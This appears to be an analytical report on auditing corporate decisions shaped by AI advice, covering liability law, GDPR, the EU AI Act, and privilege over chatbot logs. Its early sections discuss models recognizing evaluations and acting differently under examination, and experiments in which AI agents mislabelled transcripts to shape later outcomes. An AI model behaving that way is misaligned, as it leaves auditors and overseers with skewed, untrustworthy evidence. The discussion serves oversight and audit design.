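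These ratings cover catastrophic harm through any of the pathways, not how often a model skews ordinary advice. A model could nudge every grocer towards brand image for years without affecting the ratings. The ratings are also a company's judgements of its own product. METR reviewed the August assessment too, but its reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions.

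Much of the August argument depends on not having found evidence of misbehavior. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the argument, points out that many of its claims assume a model couldn't misbehave without leaving evidence. That assumption is reasonable for a weak model but becomes less so as models improve. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. The November figures make this concern more pressing. An examination of the model's internal workings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company says little about how much, or in which direction, that awareness changed what the model did.

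An auditor who investigates a business decision by rerunning the AI, known as a replay test, assumes that it responds to the auditor as it responded to the chief executive. If the AI can tell the difference, the replay shows how it behaves under examination. The auditor should therefore give more weight to what the AI wrote at the time than to what it writes when rerun.

None of this is evidence that a hidden aim explains any particular decision. An ordinary default, such as a general tendency to favor differentiation, would produce much the same memo and is a far more likely cause. Claiming that the AI manipulated the company is also very convenient for a failed executive. That claim should meet the same standard of proof as any other explanation, starting with a pattern that the request, the company's accounts and the known defaults don't explain.

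### Why AI-written summaries aren't enough

Auditors will want to use AI themselves when there are thousands of messages to read, but they risk letting the system under examination, or a closely related one, select and describe the evidence. In experimental simulations, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found cases in which AI agents mislabelled transcripts in ways that would shape later outcomes. These scenarios were artificial and don't show how often this happens in practice, but they give auditors reason to check any label or summary an AI produces.

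A reassuring summary can be weak evidence that an AI system is honest, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that the system skews its summaries. An honest system would report "nothing unusual" 95% of the time, and a skewed one 90% of the time. After reading "nothing unusual", the auditor should lower the 5% only to about 4.7%. Suppose instead that a person compares the summaries with the original messages, which would expose a skewed system 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the comparison turns up nothing, the auditor should lower the 5% to about 2.1%. The comparison is stronger evidence because it doesn't rely on the system to report honestly.

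The same reasoning applies if the system has no hidden aim. An AI that favours brand-building may not treat a memo's preference for brand-building as unusual, so it may leave that preference out of a list of surprises. If one model drafted the grocery memo, summarized it for the board and later told the auditor that the reasoning was sound, the auditor has three statements of the same opinion.

For important reviews, METR recommends using several different models and, ideally, having people verify their judgements. Models from different vendors can share the same defaults, so the human check shouldn't be dropped to save money. It needn't cover everything. If an auditor picks 60 summaries at random, compares them with the originals and finds no distortion, the true rate of distortion is probably below about 5%. The decision in dispute may involve only a few dozen requests, drafts and notes,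 and a person can read all of them in an afternoon.

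## What does the law need to know about where a decision came from?

Courts often don't need to know where a company's aim came from. If the grocery chain breaks its contracts with the suppliers of its cheapest products, it owes them compensation whether the idea came from the founder, the bonus scheme or an AI's memo. In the Krafton case, too, the judge could rule on the broken contract without deciding who had thought of the takeover.

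A decision's origin matters more when a case depends on someone's reasons. Suppose a chain dismisses a store manager who reported unsafe food, and says an AI system ranked the job as unnecessary. Whistleblower laws generally depend on the employer's real reason. If the log shows that the chief executive asked the AI for grounds to remove that manager, the ranking was a pretext. If the AI ranked every job before anyone knew about the complaint, the chain has a much better defence.

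An AI's answer can also be evidence of what someone knew. The US law firm Potomac Law warns that if an executive asks a chatbot whether the company has to make a payment, any later departure from the chatbot's answer may look knowing and wilful. This holds even if the AI contributed nothing to the goal behind the decision.

An AI-originated goal also does not excuse the people who adopt it. A director who finds a fraudulent plan in an AI's memo, understands it and votes for it intends the fraud. Cases are harder when nobody understood what the system was doing.

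### Whose state of mind counts as the company's?

Suppose the grocery chain has an AI system write its shelf labels and tells it only to increase sales. The system starts writing "Was $4, now $3" on products that the chain never sold for $4. No one at the chain asked for this or noticed it. Some consumer laws would penalize the chain anyway, but fraud requires dishonesty, and a company can be dishonest only if a legal rule attributes a state of mind to it.

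US federal courts mainly apply *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), which makes a company responsible for what an employee does in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch* explains that the rule defines the company's mental state in terms of its employees' mental states. One junior buyer's dishonest intent would therefore be enough to establish the company's.

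To decide whether a company was at fault, English courts traditionally looked only at its "directing mind and will", roughly its board and top executives. In the leading case, *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass*, a shopper paid full price for washing powder that Tesco had advertised at a discount, because a store manager hadn't checked the shelves. In 1971 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that the manager wasn't part of Tesco's directing mind, and Tesco escaped conviction. The rule favours large companies because their top people seldom handle such details.

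Parliament widened the rule for holding companies criminally liable in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. A company now commits an economic crime, such as fraud, if a senior manager commits it while acting within their authority. A senior manager is any individual who plays a significant role in running a substantial part of the business, or in deciding how to run it, whatever their job title. In 2025 the government introduced a bill to extend the rule to all crimes. The new test depends more on who has real authority than the old one did, but it covers only individuals, so an AI system can't be a senior manager however closely people follow its advice.

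Australia's federal Criminal Code goes furthest. Prosecutors can establish a company's intention, knowledge or recklessness by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. "Culture" includes policies, rules and ordinary practices. The chain might be guilty if it paid managers for promotional sales and routinely ignored complaints about labels, because an institutional incentive can help to prove intent. But prosecutors have seldom used these provisions, and they must still show that an employee, agent or officer carried out the physical part of the offence, which is harder if the AI system updates electronic labels by itself.

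| Rule | Who must have known about the false discounts? |
|---|---|
| *Respondeat superior* (US) | Any employee whose job involved them |
| Directing mind (England) | Someone at the top of the company |
| Senior managers (UK) | Someone who helps run a substantial part of it |
| Corporate culture (Australia) | Possibly nobody |

### Could an algorithm be part of a company's mind?

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, thinks companies will increasingly escape liability as software replaces the employees whose intentions count in law. On Oxford Law Blogs (2019), Diamantis gave the examples of a trading algorithm that uses inside information and retailers' pricing algorithms that settle on the same high prices. The law may encourage companies to automate before testing a system properly, because they face less legal risk from an algorithm's misconduct than from an employee's.

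*The Extended Corporate Mind* (Diamantis, 2020) proposes that when a company uses an algorithm to do an employee's job, courts should attribute to the company the mental state they would if employees had behaved the same way. The proposal draws on a theory from philosophy that a mind includes anything that sufficiently assists thought, even a calculator, so a company's mind could include its algorithms. Suppose a store chain's algorithm put thousands of false discounts on shelf labels over a year, all of which increased sales. A court would imagine that a clerk had written the labels. If it would infer that the clerk meant to mislead shoppers, it would conclude that the chain did too.

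A company must also have acted. The law treats what employees do as the company's own action because the company controls it and benefits from it. In *Algorithms Acting Badly*, Diamantis (2021) argues that both reasons also apply to a company's algorithms. Making the algorithm itself a legal person would achieve little, because it can't be jailed and has no money to pay a fine.

One objection is that a company could be guilty of intending something that no human foresaw. Companies already answer for employee misconduct that management knew nothing about, but in those cases at least one person had a guilty mind. Legislators could instead penalize harmful results without requiring intent, but they would have to rewrite a lot of law. Diamantis notes that many of the most important corporate liability statutes require purpose or knowledge.

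The argument from control is also weaker when a firm rents its AI system. The grocery chain controls what it asks and what it does with the answer, but the vendor controls the training, and Park's experiments suggest that training can limit how far a firm's requests change the system's recommendations. If one default misled the customers of a thousand shops, courts would find a separate corporate intention in each shop, even though they all had the same outside cause.

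It's also unclear what counts as a company's knowledge. An AI system might be able to find a safety report among ten million files in seconds, but that doesn't mean the company knew about it if nobody searched for it. To help make this distinction, *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes formal measures of corporate knowledge that courts and auditors could examine.

The proposal would change little for strategic choices. A court can't infer a purpose from a pattern when there is only one decision, and a board that votes for a plan usually supplies the intent the law requires. The proposal matters more for prices, loans and other decisions that software makes in large numbers. Origin would matter less legally in those cases, because the company would have the same state of mind whether the pattern came from its staff or its software.

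### Can directors rely on an AI's advice?

The law doesn't expect directors to check everything themselves. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, section 141(e) of the General Corporation Law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers and employees. It also protects reliance on any other "person" who advises the company, if the directors reasonably believe the matter is within that person's expertise and the company chose the person with reasonable care.

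Software isn't a legal person, so a chatbot probably doesn't qualify as an outside adviser. The company that sells the chatbot is a legal person, but it has expressed no opinion about whether the grocery chain should go upmarket.

This gap may seldom matter, because an officer usually presents the AI's work to the board. If the chief executive presents an AI-drafted memo, the directors can rely on it as the chief executive's report. Their protection then depends more on who presented the memo than on who or what wrote it, so they have little reason to ask where it came from.

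The protection that section 141(e) gives directors has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Trans Union's directors had approved the company's sale at a two-hour meeting, mainly on the strength of a 20-minute talk by its chief executive. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the section protects "good faith, not blind, reliance" and found the directors grossly negligent. A board that knew a memo came from a chatbot, saw no sources for its claims and asked no questions would be in a similarly weak position. Its members might still not have to pay damages, because Delaware has since let companies exempt directors from damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith or disloyalty.

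South African lawyers and forensic specialists have addressed AI more directly. *AI in the boardroom* (Davison, 2026) reports that Elani Vogel of Loxton Forensics concludes that directors must make decisions themselves. Vogel bases this on the Companies Act, earlier court cases and King V, the country's corporate governance code, which requires clear accountability for the effects of AI, with human oversight and a way to override it. In a 1980 case about the Fisheries Development Corporation, a judge said that directors may rely on information but must consider it and use their own judgement. Researchers at the University of Fort Hare add that the Companies Act lets directors delegate their duties only to a natural or juristic person, and an AI is neither.

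Vogel suggests having a human expert check and interpret the AI's output before it reaches the board. This should catch invented figures, but it may not catch goals that came from the AI. An expert could verify every number in the grocery memo and still pass on the priority it gives to brand image, because nobody had asked which goal should come first. The expert's signature might also make the AI's influence harder to see.

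### When does a score become a decision?

European data protection law gives people rights that depend on how a decision about them was made. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company might hope to avoid the restriction by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends.

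The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a version of this problem in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to pay their debts. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how its scoring worked, but wouldn't disclose how it weighted her data. It argued that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions.

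The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, people would have no effective right to an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't be required to explain it.

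The grocery chain's move upmarket isn't a decision about an individual, so Article 22 doesn't apply to it. But auditors could still use the Article 22 test, because it is based on how much an output influences a decision in practice, regardless of who gives final approval. The test resembles Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority, with the advantage that judges already use it.

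The court didn't say what counts as "strongly". A bank's refusal rate can't settle the matter, and neither can an acceptance rate, because the bank might have refused most of the same applicants based on its own records.

A lender can also rely heavily on a score that serves the lender's own aim, since banks wanted to avoid bad loans before they bought any scores. The test would be most useful to an auditor at the start, for choosing which AI outputs to investigate. Tracing where the aim came from would still require the original requests and a replay test.

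### Does the EU's AI Act require the right records?

The EU's AI Act requires logging and human oversight for systems it classifies as high-risk, and both would help an auditor. The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The company that provides the system and the organization that uses it must each keep any logs they control for at least six months. The system's design must let people understand its limitations, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. The organization using it must assign oversight to people with suitable training and the authority to act.

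Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval.

The list of sensitive uses includes hiring and managing workers, credit scoring, education and policing. It doesn't include advice on corporate strategy, so the grocery memo falls outside these duties, as would an AI's advice on a merger or a new market. But if the chain carried out the strategy by closing its cheapest stores and used an AI system to choose which employees to dismiss, the duties could apply to that system. An auditor might then find good logs of the dismissals but no record of the conversation that led to the closures.

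Even a log that complies with the Act may not show the aim behind a decision. The log is meant to help people identify risks and monitor how the system works, and nobody has to record why a manager asked a question. Six months of logs is also a short record for tracing strategy, since a board may need years to discover a mistake.

### Are conversations with a chatbot confidential?

Without a compulsory log, the best evidence of an aim may be a private conversation with a chatbot. In US lawsuits, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other, with two exceptions that matter here. Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications between clients and their lawyers made to get or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation, although judges disagree about how far it covers work that no lawyer requested.

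Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work product doctrine protected 31 documents recording an executive's conversations with Claude. Prosecutors had accused the executive, Bradley Heppner, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. Heppner used Claude to work out possible defences and later shared the results with his lawyers. Judge Rakoff ruled that the conversations weren't privileged, because Claude isn't a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to pass users' data to third parties, including regulators. The documents weren't work product either, because Heppner had prepared them on his own initiative. Rakoff left open whether privilege might have applied if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude.

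Other courts have been more protective of work product. The table gives three rulings from 2026 that Potomac Law summarizes.

| Case | Whose conversations? | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Warner v. Gilbarco* (federal court, Michigan) | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Protected, because ChatGPT is a tool and using it didn't reveal anything to an opponent |
| *Morgan v. V2X* (federal court, Colorado) | A litigant without a lawyer | Protected, but with strict conditions on giving confidential evidence to an AI tool |
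| *Tate Group v. Legacy* (Texas Business Court) | Conversations involving a third-party defendant | Some protected, but the court ordered disclosure of all the discovery materials shared with ChatGPT |

People who represent themselves do the work a lawyer would otherwise do, which explains part of the difference from *Heppner*. The judges also disagreed about whether typing something into a chatbot discloses it to someone else, and the Texas court rejected Rakoff's reasoning.

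These rulings would not protect most conversations about strategy, since the user is neither seeking legal advice nor preparing for a lawsuit. If the grocery chain's chief executive asked an AI how to raise the margin, an opponent in a relevant lawsuit could probably obtain the request. Paying for a business version may not help. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the ruling's logic extends to some enterprise services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions.

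The article recommends that lawyers oversee any use of AI in legal matters. That is reasonable advice, but it could make audits harder. A company that routed every awkward strategic question through its lawyers would at least have an argument for withholding the conversations in which its aims took shape. (In Krafton's case nobody claimed privilege, because the chief executive had pasted ChatGPT's answers into messages to colleagues.)

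A right to see conversations also doesn't help if they have been deleted. Potomac Law notes that consumer services may delete temporary chats after 30 days. It advises companies that expect a lawsuit to preserve requests, answers and standing instructions, and to ask employees about their personal accounts.

Auditors should also keep records of their own use of AI. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a case in which an expert witness's team used AI to pick the documents she reviewed. A federal judge held that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions and therefore fell under the disclosure rules, but nobody had kept a complete record of them.

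### Who could carry out the audit?

Internal auditors know the company and can usually see its emails and systems, so they could easily check whether staff keep the requests behind each board paper. But they normally report to a committee of the board, which also approves their mandate, so they are badly placed to ask whether the chair got an aim from a chatbot. External auditors are more independent, but their job is to judge whether the financial statements are fair, not to find out why the company chose its strategy.

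Shareholders can do some investigating themselves. Delaware lets them inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as looking into suspected wrongdoing. In 2025 it limited this right mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. A shareholder of the grocery chain might therefore see the AI-drafted memo but not what the chief executive typed to get it.

A court monitor can have much stronger powers, but only for the purposes the court sets. RealPage's monitor, for example, checks whether the company obeys the settlement, not why any landlord wanted higher rents.

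In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that the controls work, an independent external auditor assesses them separately, and a committee of independent directors receives reports from everyone involved.

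In December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year. They also aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

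These auditors will examine the companies that make AI models, not the companies that use the models for advice. They might learn things that help trace a goal, such as how a vendor tests for unintended tendencies. But the accord doesn't require them to find out whether a model favours premium brands over cheap food, and it gives them no access to a customer's board papers. If the grocery chain's owners wanted to trace the decision to go upmarket, they would have to hire their own auditor, with a contract that covered the directors' chats and the vendor's records of which model version had answered them.
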